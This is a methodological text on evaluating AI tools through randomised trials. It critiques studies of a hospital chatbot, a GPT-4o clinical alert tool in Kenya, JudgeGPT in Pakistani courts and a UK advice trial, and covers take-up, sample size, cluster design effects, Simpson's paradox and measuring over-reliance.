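The formula compares whole randomly assigned groups, so it avoids the self-selection that would distort a direct comparison of users with non-users. But its result applies only to the kind of people who use a chatbot when a hospital sends them one, so we can't conclude that prescriptions would fall by 27 points if every patient used it.

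If people in the comparison group can also get the treatment, researchers divide by the difference in use between the groups instead of by take-up. In their study of covert persuasion, Velez and colleagues divided by the difference between the groups in how many people had heard the assigned argument.

The result also depends on what counts as use. Velez and colleagues counted anyone who had heard the argument at least once, whether five times or only in passing. In the hospital, a single exchange counted as use. The 27 points are therefore an average over mostly brief conversations, and we can infer little from them about the effect of a long one.

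### Do the assumptions hold?

Dividing by take-up is valid only if the offer affects people solely by getting them to use the chatbot and does not discourage anyone from using it.

There is good reason to doubt here that the offer acts only through use. The hospital sent a separate message encouraging patients to use the tool before their visit, and Chen's registration describes prompting them to learn about their condition and prepare in advance. A patient could read the message, ignore the link, and still look up their symptoms elsewhere or write a list of questions.

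Even a small effect on the people who ignored the link would change the estimate for users, because so many people ignored it. If the messages alone reduced prescriptions among non-users by 1 percentage point, the effect on users would be (4.6 − 0.83 × 1) / 0.171, or about 22 points instead of 27. If the messages reduced prescriptions among non-users by 2 points, the effect on users would be about 17 points.

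The size of the estimates adds to the doubt. If users would otherwise have received prescriptions at the comparison group's rate of 88.8 percent, the chatbot reduced that to about 62 percent, usually with a single reply. The chatbot is estimated to have reduced users' rate of prescriptions for traditional Chinese medicine by 13 percentage points. By a rough calculation from the chat logs, no more than about 13 percent of users received a warning about it, so nearly every warning would have had to prevent a prescription to account for the whole fall. Broader warnings about medicines may have helped, and the margin of error is wide (about 5 to 21 points). But the estimate could also be this large because the offer affected some people who never opened the link.

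A third group that received the encouragement to prepare but no link would have shown whether encouragement alone changed prescriptions. Without one, researchers can look at people who almost never use the chatbot. Take-up in the trial fell steeply with age, so few of the oldest patients would have opened the link. If the offer changed their prescriptions anyway, it must have worked in some way other than through the chatbot.

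The same problem arises when employees get an AI tool at work. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment with customer service agents at the Chinese company Alibaba, also used randomly assigned access to estimate the effect of using the tool. It notes that access could affect agents even when they don't use the assistant's suggestions. For example, an agent might read a suggestion, type something different, and still learn from it.

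**The offer puts nobody off using the chatbot.** The formula fails if the offer makes some people less likely to use the chatbot. In the hospital, nobody could use this chatbot without a link, so nobody in the comparison group was using it. *Estimating the Complier Average Causal Effect in Randomised Controlled Trials with Non-Compliance* (2025) gives this as a standard case in which the assumption holds automatically.

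**Other chatbots.** Patients without a link could still use a different chatbot. Chen and colleagues argue that few of the hospital's patients would have been using AI already, because most were rural and had little experience of digital technology. But the unexposed physicians guessed, on average, that 16.2 percent of their patients had consulted an AI tool before visits that month. Physicians who had seen patients with the hospital's chatbot guessed 25.2 percent. These are only impressions, but if the first figure is roughly right, about as many patients used other chatbots as used the hospital's when offered it.

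The comparison is still valid, but this changes what the 27 points mean. They are the effect of the hospital's chatbot compared with whatever its users would have done without it, and some would have asked another chatbot. If a quarter of the users would have received the same advice from another chatbot, the hospital's chatbot made no difference to them, and the whole effect came from the other three-quarters. For those people, the effect would be 4.6 / (0.75 × 0.171), or about 36 points.

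This problem will be worse in most new trials. In a city where most people already use a chatbot, offering them another one might have almost no effect, even if chatbots in general had changed medical care a great deal.

### How many people a trial needs

Low take-up also makes trials much larger. For an outcome that either happens or doesn't, a common rule of thumb gives the number of people needed in each group:

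n ≈ 16 × p × (1 − p) / d²

Here p is the share of people who have the outcome, such as a prescription, and d is the difference between the groups that the researchers want to detect. The measured difference varies by chance with a standard deviation of about √(2p(1 − p)/n). To have an 80 percent chance of a significant result at the usual 5 percent level, d must be about 2.8 times that standard deviation. Solving for n gives a factor of 2 × 2.8², or about 16.

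In the formula, d is the effect of the offer, which shrinks in proportion to take-up. Because the formula squares d, halving take-up quadruples the number of people the trial needs. At 17 percent take-up, it needs about 35 times as many people (1/0.17²) as at full take-up. The table shows how many people are needed to detect a 5-point effect on users when 87 percent of patients would normally get a prescription.

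| Take-up | Effect of the offer | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5 points | about 720 |
| 50% | 2.5 points | about 2,900 |
| 17% | 0.85 points | about 25,000 |
| 5% | 0.25 points | about 290,000 |

The registration leaves the smallest effect the trial could detect blank, but the formula can be used to calculate it. With about 5,830 visits per group, the trial had a good chance of detecting a change in prescriptions of at least 1.8 percentage points, which corresponds to an effect on users of about 10 points. The trial detected the effect on prescriptions because it was so large. For return visits, the smallest detectable change was about 1.9 points, so the observed fall of 1.2 points is inconclusive.

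Researchers need fewer participants if they randomise later. Suppose the hospital had sent everyone the link, then randomly shown each patient who opened it either the chatbot or an ordinary page about the clinic. At 17 percent take-up, the same 11,666 visits would have supplied about 1,000 patients for each group, enough to detect an effect on users of about 4 points instead of 10. This design would lose little, since the effect on users applies only to people who would open the link. Both groups would also have received the same messages, so the messages could not distort the comparison. But patients who open a link hoping for advice and get the clinic page may be especially likely to ask another chatbot.

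### Invitations, waiting lists and different versions

Offering a new chatbot is only one way to use chance, and the alternatives answer different questions.

| What chance decides | What researchers learn | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets access | What happens when a service offers the model | Many people ignore the offer |
| Who gets an invitation or payment to use a model | What use does to people who needed a push | The push may change use only slightly |
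| Who gets access first | What the model does during the wait | People know they are waiting, and the comparison ends when they stop |
| How the model behaves | Which version works better | It can't show whether either version is better than none |

When a chatbot is already open to everyone, researchers can't withhold it, but they can encourage some people to use it. *Causal inference via implied interventions* (2025) describes such *encouragement designs* as common in health and education, where the encouragement is usually information or a subsidy. In *Guidance Over Adoption* (Gallegos, 2026), an experiment at a Chilean university, encouraging randomly chosen econometrics students to adopt a GPT-based study assistant before their midterm exam increased their use of it.

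In an invitation study, people in both groups may use the model, so researchers have to consider whether the invitation puts off some people who would otherwise have used it. In an invented example, 30 percent of people use a chatbot without a reminder and 50 percent use it with one. The reminder draws in 22 percent of people but puts off 2 percent. If using the chatbot changes the outcome by 5 points for the people drawn in and by 20 for those put off, the formula gives (22 × 5 − 2 × 20) / 20, or 3.5 points, which is lower than the true effect on either set of people.

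Paying people to use a chatbot usually changes their use more than reminding them does, but paid users may be less attentive and may ask it things they would never otherwise ask. Velez and colleagues paid all their participants to use the chatbot, so payment could not explain the differences between groups, but it did make the setting less natural.

**Waiting lists.** Researchers can promise everyone the model and randomly choose who gets it first. Volunteers may accept this more readily than being refused. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) assigned 486 students at three US institutions either to use Flourish, a wellbeing app with a chatbot, or to wait. The app group was supposed to use it at least twice a week and averaged about three and a half days a week. After six weeks, they reported more positive feelings than the waiting students, by 0.33 standard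 deviations. The researchers found no significant effect on depression, anxiety or stress.

The students reported all of these outcomes themselves, and they knew which group they were in. Those with the app may have felt better because they expected to, or because someone was taking an interest in them. Cachia and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule this out without an active control, such as a different app. A student told to wait six weeks for help may also put off seeing a counsellor, which would make the app look better than it is. Two of the researchers work for the company that makes the app, and a third holds shares in it, though others recruited the students and collected the data.

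A comparison with people on a waiting list lasts only as long as they wait. In *GPT Chatbots for Alleviating Anxiety and Depression* (2025), a small pilot with Afghan women, two groups each chatted for an hour with a different chatbot while a third waited. The women filled in questionnaires a week later, and the waiting group got their own conversation the next day. After that, there was no group without a chatbot to compare against. A longer wait would have solved this, but it's harder to justify for people in distress. A waiting list makes no sense for urgent decisions, such as what to do about a tight chest.

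**Different versions.** When people already use a model, researchers can give everyone the same access and randomise how the model behaves. Tan and colleagues did this in the Google Health app with their structured and plain chatbots. Of the 5,960 people they randomised, 1,656 started a conversation. Leaving out the rest probably introduced little bias, because people could not tell which version they had until they opened it. By a rough calculation, 27 percent of those assigned to the plain chatbot started a conversation, compared with 28 percent of those assigned to a structured one.

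The later exclusions are more worrying. The researchers also dropped conversations that were empty, were not about health, or had started in the wrong part of the app. They kept 46 percent of the conversations with the structured chatbots and 37 percent of those with the plain one. A chatbot's behaviour affects how a conversation develops, so the patients who remained in the analysis may have differed between versions. Researchers can avoid this by deciding who is eligible before the model replies.

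Changing a model's instructions may not change its conversations in the intended way. *What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (2026) discusses experiments in which some people get a chatbot instructed to be rude. Researchers can estimate the effect of a rude conversation on people whose conversations the instructions made ruder. But some people argue back when a chatbot is rude, while others stop talking to it. If the instructions expose some people to more rudeness and others to less, the calculation isn't valid, for the same reason as when an invitation puts people off.

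Researchers could also randomise versions to answer the question the hospital trial left open. They could give half of the chatbot's users the cautious version and the other half one that discusses the benefits and risks of medicines and tests in equal detail. If the second group received more medicines and fewer tests, the slant in the advice would be the cause. If both groups received the same care, something else about using a chatbot before a visit must have changed what the physicians did.

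## Trials in which professionals use the model

When a doctor or judge uses the model, researchers have to decide whom to randomise. If they randomise by patient, the same doctor has the model's help with some patients and not with others, but she can't unlearn what she picked up from its earlier advice. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes how Vyonne Njeri, a clinician in Nairobi, saw a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. An alert from an AI tool prompted her to check his heart, and she heard what turned out to be a heart defect. If a trial had randomly switched the tool off for the next baby with a fast pulse, Njeri would probably have listened to the baby's heart anyway. The control group would then have shared the tool's benefit, and the trial would have understated it.

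Researchers therefore usually randomise the professionals, a form of cluster randomisation, so that all of one clinician's patients are in the same group. Randomising whole clinics would also stop colleagues from passing tips between groups, but Njeri's employer, Penda Health, has only 16 clinics, too few for a reliable comparison.

### What cluster randomisation costs

Patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results, because some clinicians are more careful than others and some work in poorer districts. A second patient of the same clinician therefore adds less information than a patient of a new one. The *design effect* is the factor by which this increases the number of patients a trial needs:

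design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of patients per clinician, and ρ (the intracluster correlation) is the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between clinicians. If ρ is 0, none of the variation comes from these differences, and the design effect is 1. If ρ is 1, all of a clinician's patients have the same result, so studying 100 of them gives no more information than studying one.

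Even a small ρ matters when each clinician sees many patients. Penda's randomised trial had about 91 patients per clinician. If ρ was 0.01, the design effect was 1 + 90 × 0.01, or 1.9, so the trial's 9,347 analysed patients provided about as much information as 4,900 independent ones. In the table, ρ stays at 0.01 while the number of patients per clinician increases.

| Patients per clinician | Design effect | Independent patients that each clinician is worth |
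|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.09 | 9 |
| 91 | 1.90 | 48 |
| 400 | 4.99 | 80 |
| 1,000 | 10.99 | 91 |

However long the trial runs, each clinician's patients provide at most as much information as 1/ρ independent patients, where ρ is the correlation between outcomes of patients who share a clinician. Here ρ is 0.01, so the limit is 100. Once each clinician has seen enough patients to approach that limit, only adding clinicians can make the trial much more precise.

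### The first Kenyan study

Penda's clinicians are mostly clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and treat patients without a doctor present. In early 2025, the company gave about half of them AI Consult, a tool that uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check their notes during the visit. The tool shows a green mark if it finds no problem and a yellow one for a moderate concern. It opens a red window for a serious concern, and the clinician must acknowledge the window before continuing.

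*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared visits to 57 clinicians who had the tool with visits to 49 who did not, 39,849 visits in all. Penda had randomly divided the clinicians within each of 15 clinics. A panel of 108 physicians, who did not know about the tool, rated the notes from a sample of 5,666 visits. They found 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors in the group with the tool, or about one fewer diagnostic error in every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error in every 14.

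The physicians saw only the notes, so they could not tell whether a clinician had failed to ask a question or had asked it and not written down the answer. The largest fall, 32 percent, was in errors of history-taking and examination, where such omissions are likely to be common. Some of the improvement may therefore have been in how clinicians wrote their notes. In follow-up calls, 3.8 percent of patients in the group with the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 percent in the group without it. This difference could be due to chance, and fewer than four in ten patients answered.

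In the first month of the study, clinicians with the tool left serious problems uncorrected only slightly less often than those without it. Penda then began to coach the clinicians who had the tool, appointed enthusiasts in each clinic, and told each clinician how they ranked against their colleagues. The reported effect was larger after this campaign began, so the study tested the campaign as well as the software. A clinic that installed the tool without the coaching might see a smaller effect, and this much attention might have improved clinicians' notes even with a worse tool. OpenAI funded the study, chose the physicians who rated the notes, and took part in the analysis.

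### The cluster-randomised trial

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, measured the same tool's effect on patients' health. They randomly assigned 52 clinical officers to use the records system with the tool and 51 to use it without. Between April and July 2025, they enrolled 9,691 patients. Research assistants phoned the patients 3 and 14 days after the visit, and a panel of Kenyan family physicians decided which patients had a treatment failure. Treatment failure meant coming back with the same symptoms, needing emergency or higher-level care, or suffering harm such as a missed diagnosis or death. Neither the assistants nor the panel knew which patients' clinicians had used the tool.

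Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the group with the tool (2.2 percent) and for 94 of 4,654 in the control group (2.0 percent). After adjustment for differences between clinics and between clinicians, the odds of failure were an estimated 23 percent lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 95 percent confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), but the result is compatible with anything from a 45 percent reduction to an 8 percent increase.

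Earlier use of the tool may have affected the control clinicians. The trial began four days after the first study ended, in the same network and with a new random assignment, so some of them had probably just spent 11 weeks using the tool. Clinicians seem to learn from it, since the share of visits in which its first response was red fell from 45 to 35 percent during the first study among those who had it. If control clinicians kept using what they had learned, the trial would have understated the tool's effect.

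### How the result changed direction

The raw percentages slightly favour the control group, but the adjusted estimate favours the tool. This can happen when the two groups are spread unevenly across clinics with different failure rates. In the invented example below, the tool reduces failures in both clinics.

| | With the tool | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 58 of 2,000 failed (2.9%) | 40 of 1,000 failed (4.0%) |
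| Clinic with healthier patients | 8 of 1,000 failed (0.8%) | 20 of 2,000 failed (1.0%) |
| Both clinics together | 66 of 3,000 failed (2.2%) | 60 of 3,000 failed (2.0%) |

The tool looks worse overall because most of its patients came from the clinic where treatment fails more often. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

The real groups were just as uneven. One clinic, Zimmerman, supplied 23 percent of the patients in the group with the tool and 9 percent of those in the control group. Another, Pipeline, supplied 2 percent and 13 percent. The main analysis allowed each clinic and clinician to have a different underlying failure rate, so it relied more on comparisons within clinics. A few clinicians with many patients and many failures could also have contributed to the reversal, because every patient counts equally in the raw percentages, while the main analysis gives such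 clinicians less weight.

The adjusted estimate is better because it accounts for where the tool's users happened to work. But unlike the raw percentages, it depends on the statistical model. Agweyu and colleagues report that the estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured the tool. Their statistical model estimated all the clinics together and pulled each estimate towards the average, so these 14 results are not independent confirmations. Researchers can make such reversals less likely by dividing the clinicians equally within each clinic, as Penda did in the first study.

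The researchers lost contact with 61 patients in the group with the tool and 29 in the control group. These numbers are small, but they add some uncertainty because the groups differed by only eight failures.

### How small an effect the trial could detect

The researchers planned the trial to detect a fall in treatment failures from 2 to 1 percent. Few interventions halve the failure rate in primary care, where many patients get better or worse whatever the clinician does.

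The sample-size formula used for the hospital chatbot trial also works here if researchers multiply its result by the design effect. With about 4,670 patients per group and a design effect of 1.9, the trial had a good chance of detecting only changes of about 1.1 percentage points or more. If the tool reduces the odds of failure by 23 percent, the failure rate would fall from 2.0 to about 1.55 percent, a change that would take roughly 29,000 patients per group to detect. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told Michigan Public that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

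Enrolling more patients with the same 103 clinicians would not have been enough to detect a change of 0.45 points. If ρ is 0.01, their patients could never provide more information than 10,300 independent patients, which is enough to detect a change of about 0.8 points. With 91 patients per clinician, a trial of 58,000 patients would need about 650 clinicians, more than six times as many as took part.

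So the trial makes a large benefit unlikely but provides little evidence for or against a small one. It provides even less evidence about rare harms, because only 31 of the analysed patients died or went to hospital, 14 in the group with the tool and 17 in the control group.

### Better notes and similar decisions

The panel also rated the notes from 2,000 visits. With the tool, the odds of a better rating were about 70 percent higher for each of diagnosis, treatment plan and completeness. This agrees with the first study. However, clinicians could copy the tool's suggestions into their notes, so GPT-4o may have written some of the text the panel rated.

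The researchers found little sign that the tool changed decisions about particular conditions. Clinicians with the tool newly diagnosed high blood pressure in 4.7 percent of eligible adults, compared with 5.5 percent in the control group. Among feverish patients, 76 percent received antibiotics with the tool and 79 percent without it. Both differences could be due to chance. Average spending on antibiotics was about 15 cents lower per patient with the tool, more than the 4 cents the model cost to run. Clinicians with the tool might have prescribed fewer antibiotics or chosen cheaper ones.

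What clinicians did after red alerts helps explain the lack of a clear effect on patients. The panel reviewed 1,000 of these alerts and rated the advice as safe and appropriate in 918 cases, neutral in 40 and unsafe or inappropriate in 42. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 19.5 percent of cases, partly in 57.3 percent and not at all in 23.2 percent. The panel considered the clinician's response unjustified in 71.6 percent of cases. Since most of the advice was good, the main problem must have been that clinicians did not fully follow it, rather than that they were misled by bad advice.

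Clinicians who didn't follow the advice may have had reasons that weren't in the notes. In the first study, some wrote up visits after the patient had gone to collect the medicine, and others disliked going back on what they had just told a patient. The trial added no incentives to follow the tool, so it realistically shows what happens when a clinic makes such advice available, but it is a poor guide to what would happen if clinicians followed the advice more often.

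### JudgeGPT in Pakistan's courts

Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026), in *Courts of Tomorrow*, ran a much larger trial with 1,559 trial judges from 118 courts. They built JudgeGPT, a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4 models that searches about 129,000 Pakistani court opinions and statutes and cites the passages it uses. The trial had three groups:

- **Access and targeted training:** 1,197 judges received JudgeGPT and a course on using it, which covered drafting, legal research and checking for invented citations.
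- **Access and generic training:** 180 judges received JudgeGPT and a course on technology and law that did not teach them how to use it.
- **Generic training only:** 182 judges took the second course and did not receive JudgeGPT.

The third group is an active control. Its members also volunteered, attended lectures and earned certificates, so none of these things can explain a difference between the groups.

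Targeted training led judges to use the model much more than generic training did. Forty weeks after receiving access, judges with targeted training had logged in nearly 60 times on average and sent more than 200 prompts, compared with about 20 logins and fewer than 50 prompts for those with generic training. Targeted training also shifted use towards improving and summarising text, and away from general legal questions, where a wrong answer is harder to spot.

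**How assignment changed.** The paper describes a single random assignment to three groups, but *Courts of Tomorrow Experimental Design* (2024), which the researchers registered partway through the trial, describes two random assignments.

| Lottery | Judges | What chance decided |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 979 | 487 got access and targeted training at once, and 492 got the same in September |
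| October 2024 | 580 later volunteers | 218 got access and targeted training, 180 got access and generic training, and 182 got generic training only |

Judges from the first lottery could not be placed in either group with generic training. About four in five of the judges with targeted training came from the first lottery, while all the judges they were compared with came from the second. Early volunteers reported a heavier workload and more confidence in their legal research than late ones, so comparing all 1,197 judges with the 182 controls mixes the effect of JudgeGPT with the differences between the two.

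The survey results depend on which judges are counted. Among all the judges who responded, access to JudgeGPT with targeted training raised the share who said they frequently used generative AI by about 13 percentage points. Among only the targeted judges from the second lottery, the effect was about 8 points and could be due to chance. About 55 percent of the control judges also said they used generative AI frequently, so the trial compares JudgeGPT with whatever chatbots judges were already using rather than with no AI.

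### Did the courts decide more cases?

Mehmood and colleagues report that JudgeGPT with targeted training increased the number of resolved cases by 6.3 percent, or 1,848 a year, in a district with a typical share of trained judges. They did not have counts of resolved cases for each judge, so they used official yearly totals for each district and tested whether the 2024 totals rose more in districts where a larger share of judges had received access that March.

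This comparison is weaker than one between individual judges chosen by lottery. The share of a district's judges with access depends on how many volunteered as well as on the draw. Districts with many volunteers may have had more energetic judges, or leaders who were pushing to clear the backlog. The researchers adjusted for the number of judges in the district but not for the number of volunteers. Adjusting for both would have let them compare districts that had the same number of volunteers but different numbers drawn. The other 492 judges from the first lottery also got access in September, so the totals for 2024 include several months of their work with JudgeGPT.

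The 6.3 percent comes from multiplying the estimated effect by a share of trained judges of 0.20, but the paper's summary statistics list a maximum of 48 for this share, which can't exceed 1. If the variable contains counts of judges for some districts, the calculation is wrong. The number of cases resolved nationwide rose by half between 2023 and 2024, so something else changed in the courts that year. When the researchers used the logarithm of the number of trained judges instead of their share, the increase was only marginally significant with all control variables included.

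The size of the effect is another reason for doubt. By the paper's calculation, each judge with JudgeGPT resolved about 462 more cases a year, a third more than before. That would be about 355 extra cases over 40 weeks, but the average judge with targeted training sent only a little over 200 prompts in that time. Nearly two extra cases per prompt is hard to believe, especially as these judges didn't report working longer hours.

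The researchers could have tested this better with the first lottery. Until September 2024, the 487 judges with access and the 492 still waiting differed only by chance. In the survey before training, the number of cases a judge had decided in the past month had a standard deviation of about 155. With groups of that size, the researchers would have had a good chance of detecting a difference of about 28 cases a month, and the paper's estimate implies a difference of 38.5. They would have needed only each judge's own case count. The registered plan did not list resolved cases among its main outcomes, and Mehmood and colleagues explain that they got access to the official records only later.

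### Were the decisions any better?

Mehmood and colleagues used two measures of quality. The first was the number of appeals per 1,000 resolved cases, which fell by less than 1 percent in a district with a typical share of trained judges. This fall is weak evidence of better decisions, although a rise would have been a warning sign. People may accept a bad judgment because they can't afford to appeal. The rate also falls if courts resolve more cases late in the year and the appeals arrive the year after, even if the decisions are no better. Reversals by higher courts would be a better measure of quality, but they may take several years.

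For the second measure, judges submitted opinions they wrote before and after the training. GPT-5-mini compared pairs of opinions by the same judge and picked the one with clearer facts, better reasoning and higher overall quality. It picked the later opinion in about 59 percent of comparisons for judges with access and targeted training, and in 42 percent for the control group.

This result covers only 259 of the 1,559 judges, and those 259 chose which opinions to submit. It could also be due to chance. The researchers estimated the effect on judges who used JudgeGPT, but assignment only weakly predicted use in this small sample, which makes the usual significance test unreliable. A test designed for that situation gave a p-value of 0.194.

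Two Pakistani lawyers checked 90 of the pairs. Leaving out ties, they agreed with each other 73.0 percent of the time and with GPT 70.6 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. So GPT was about as good as a second lawyer at predicting a lawyer's preference. But a language model may favour text that a language model helped to write, and the later opinions of judges with JudgeGPT contained more text that a detector classed as AI-generated. The first Kenyan study gives some reason for this concern, because treatment errors there fell by 22 percent according to GPT-4.1's ratings of the notes but by 13 percent according to the physicians' ratings.

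A more serious limit is that neither the lawyers nor the model had the evidence from the case, and a well-argued opinion can still send the wrong person to prison. To find out whether JudgeGPT leads to better decisions, researchers could give experienced judges the complete files of randomly chosen cases from both groups and ask how they would have ruled. The trial provides some evidence that courts worked faster, but no good evidence on whether they decided more cases correctly.

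### Detecting over-reliance

Over-reliance means following the model's wrong advice when one would have decided correctly without it. Professionals are supposed to catch the model's mistakes, but Njeri's team may see five or six patients an hour, and a Pakistani trial judge decides over 100 cases a month. Checking advice takes time, and people have little reason to keep checking a tool that is usually right.

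A simple way to look for over-reliance is to have experts identify wrong advice and count how often professionals followed it. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (Sivanathan, Nageswaran et al., 2026) cites a safety study of a model in 16 Kenyan clinics. The model made harmful recommendations in 7.8 percent of visits, and clinicians adopted them at least partly in 59 percent of those visits, though reviewers found that no patient had come to harm. In the cluster-randomised trial, clinicians at least partly followed 77 percent of red alerts, nearly all of which were good advice. The comparison is rough because the studies sampled different advice, but it suggests that clinicians were only somewhat more likely to follow good advice than harmful advice. The health workers in Nigeria also hardly distinguished between helpful and unhelpful comments.

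However, some of those clinicians might have made the same mistakes without the model's advice. Researchers need to know what similar clinicians do in the same cases when they don't see the wrong advice.

Penda's software can provide this information. During the first study, it ran in "shadow mode" for the control group, where the model checked their notes and the system stored its alerts without showing them. Penda used these hidden alerts to discover that visible alerts were making little difference in the first month. The invented figures below show how researchers could use hidden alerts to measure over-reliance.

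| Type of advice | Clinician's plan matches it when the alert is visible | Clinician's plan matches it when the alert is hidden | Effect of showing the alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 70 of 100 | 40 of 100 | +30 points |
| Wrong | 25 of 100 | 10 of 100 | +15 points |

Only 15 of the 25 clinicians who seemed to follow the wrong advice did so because they saw it. If 918 of 1,000 alerts were right and 42 wrong, as in the trial, showing them would lead to about 275 more good plans and 6 more bad ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how dangerous the 6 bad plans are. Because so few alerts are wrong, researchers would have to review many thousands of alerts to measure over-reliance precisely. They should compare only the first alert in each visit, because a clinician who has seen one alert may write different notes afterwards.

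The way managers measure use can encourage over-reliance. Penda ranked clinicians by how rarely they finished a visit with a red alert unresolved. A clinician who correctly rejected a wrong alert would have got a worse score. A fairer score would count an unresolved alert against a clinician only if a reviewer had found the alert to be right, and would give credit for rejecting wrong alerts.

In the court trial, about a fifth of prompts asked JudgeGPT to do a substantial part of the judge's own work, such as deciding whether an accused person should get bail. Judges could rely too much on such answers, but the researchers did not check whether they adopted them. The researchers could compare JudgeGPT's drafts with the final opinions and record how often judges opened the cited passages before relying on them. Experts would also have to review the cases, because a judge who copies a draft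 without opening any of its sources may still have reached the right decision.

Professionals may also lose the ability to work without the tool. The fall in first-response red alerts in Kenya suggests that clinicians were learning, though they may have learned only to write notes that avoid alerts. Researchers could find out by switching the tool off for randomly chosen clinicians after a year and having physicians examine their patients and those of colleagues who had never used it.

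## Following people who ask about their own lives

Researchers who study chatbot advice on personal decisions have to rely mostly on what people tell them. Pharmacies record prescriptions and courts record judgments, but nobody records what a person does after asking a chatbot whether to confront a sister or leave a job. The person acts days or weeks later, in private, and there is often no right answer to compare the choice with.

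### The UK advice trial

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, ran in July 2025. The 2,302 participants were broadly representative of UK adults. Each chose a topic (health, careers or relationships), answered 16 questions about their own situation, and then talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes.

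The researchers randomly divided the participants into nine groups. Eight groups discussed their problem, each with a different version of the model. The versions differed in whether the instructions stressed safety, whether they asked for specific actions, and whether the model received the participant's personal details and survey answers. The ninth group was an active control and talked about hobbies or interests. Two to three weeks later, about 95 percent of participants reported whether they had followed the model's advice and how they were feeling.

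Of the people who had discussed a problem, 75.6 percent said they had followed the model's advice, compared with 59.5 percent of the hobby group. Even in the hobby group, the model offered about 0.4 pieces of advice per exchange.

The hobby group's answers show that most people will say they followed a chatbot's advice even when it wasn't about a problem. Some probably did follow it, since trying a new game is easy. Others may have forgotten, or given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. As an extreme case, suppose that nobody in the hobby group followed any advice, so that all 59.5 percent were wrong. Suppose also that people in the other groups who had not followed the advice were just as likely to say they had. Then:

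true rate + 0.595 × (1 − true rate) = 0.756

If false claims were equally common in all the groups, the true rate would be about 40 percent. The true rate is therefore between 40 and 76 percent.

Some people would have done the same things without the advice, so even an accurate rate of advice-following doesn't measure the advice's effect on behaviour. The 16-point gap between the groups doesn't measure it either, because the groups were reporting on different advice. The gap shows only that people were more likely to say they had followed advice about a problem than advice about a hobby.

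The researchers could have measured the effect by asking both groups about the same actions. Everyone had answered the 16 questions before the random assignment, so the model could have written advice for every participant from those answers. The researchers could then have shown the advice to only one group, much as Penda's software hid alerts from its control group.

Participants were more likely to report following advice that they had found surprising. This hints that the model influenced them, because people are less likely to do surprising things without being advised to. But the researchers did not vary how surprising the advice was, so other differences between the conversations could explain the result.

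The effect of personalisation is easier to interpret, because everyone in that comparison had discussed a problem. When the model had personal information, 77.7 percent said they had followed its advice, compared with 73.6 percent when it did not. The interval for this 4-point difference ranges from close to zero to 8 points. Luettgau and colleagues suggest that the effect could be larger for chatbots that remember hundreds of earlier conversations. Neither the safety instructions nor the request for specific actions reliably changed how many people said they followed the advice.

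### Serious problems and high-stakes advice

People with moderately serious problems were the most likely to say they had followed the advice. The share was lower, but still 62 percent, among those who rated their problem as very severe. When the advice carried high stakes, more than 60 percent also said they had followed it. Luettgau and colleagues conclude that people don't adjust their reliance on the model to the possible consequences.

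That conclusion is stronger than the data allow. A language model rated the stakes by judging how consequential the advice was, how hard it would be to reverse and how long it would take to carry out. Advice to take a long evening course could therefore score higher than advice to send an angry message. Very-high-stakes advice was also rare enough that the researchers left seven participants in that category off their graph. Their estimate points towards less advice-following at higher stakes, and its interval only just includes zero, so the trial rules out a steep fall but not a modest one.

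Even very severe problems in this sample were rarely crises. The researchers recruited from the general population, arranged a single conversation, told participants to treat the advice with caution, and filtered out replies that might be harmful. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026) studies a group that such trials mostly miss, people with suicidal thoughts who turn to general chatbots for emotional support. The UK results can't be used to predict how those people respond to advice, or what happens to someone who talks to a chatbot every night for months.

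### What an active control can hide

Discussing a problem did not make people feel better than discussing a hobby. Luettgau and colleagues combined several questionnaires into a single well-being score. Straight after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored slightly lower than the hobby group. Two to three weeks later, the groups did not clearly differ, and both were roughly back to their starting scores. Personalised advice led to slightly higher well-being at follow-up than advice without personal information did, but no higher than the hobby conversation did.

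The control group prevents two mistakes in interpreting the results. People who said they had followed the advice reported larger gains in well-being, but so did people who said they had followed advice about hobbies, so this pattern doesn't show that the advice worked. About 6 to 8 percent of participants got noticeably worse on short tests for depression or anxiety, but the rates were similar in every group, so these declines aren't evidence that the chatbot caused harm.

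However, if both conversations had improved well-being by the same amount, the difference would still have been zero. The return to the starting level suggests no lasting benefit, but without a group that had no conversation, we can't tell how people's well-being would have changed anyway.

| What the comparison group does | What a difference between the groups shows | What it can hide or confuse |
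|---|---|---|
| Chats about hobbies | The effect of discussing the problem | Any benefit of chatting in general |
| Uses a scripted chatbot | The effect of replacing the script with a language model | Any benefit that both chatbots have |
| Only fills in questionnaires | The effect of the whole experience | Whether the advice helped, or the attention |
| Waits for access | The effect of getting access now | Whether waiting made people worse off |

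A trial with two kinds of comparison group can separate some of these effects. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, randomly assigned 185 adults to a therapy chatbot, ordinary ChatGPT or questionnaires alone. Comparing the two chatbots shows what the therapy design adds, and comparing either one with the questionnaires shows whether it helps. *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health* makes a narrower comparison, between a scripted version of the therapy chatbot Woebot and one with a language model added, in 160 people. Neither the participants nor the researchers knew who had which version, so expectations about AI could not easily explain a difference.

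Well-being may also be the wrong measure of good advice. Someone who follows a chatbot's suggestion to get a lump examined, or to tell a partner about a debt, may feel worse for several weeks and still have chosen well.

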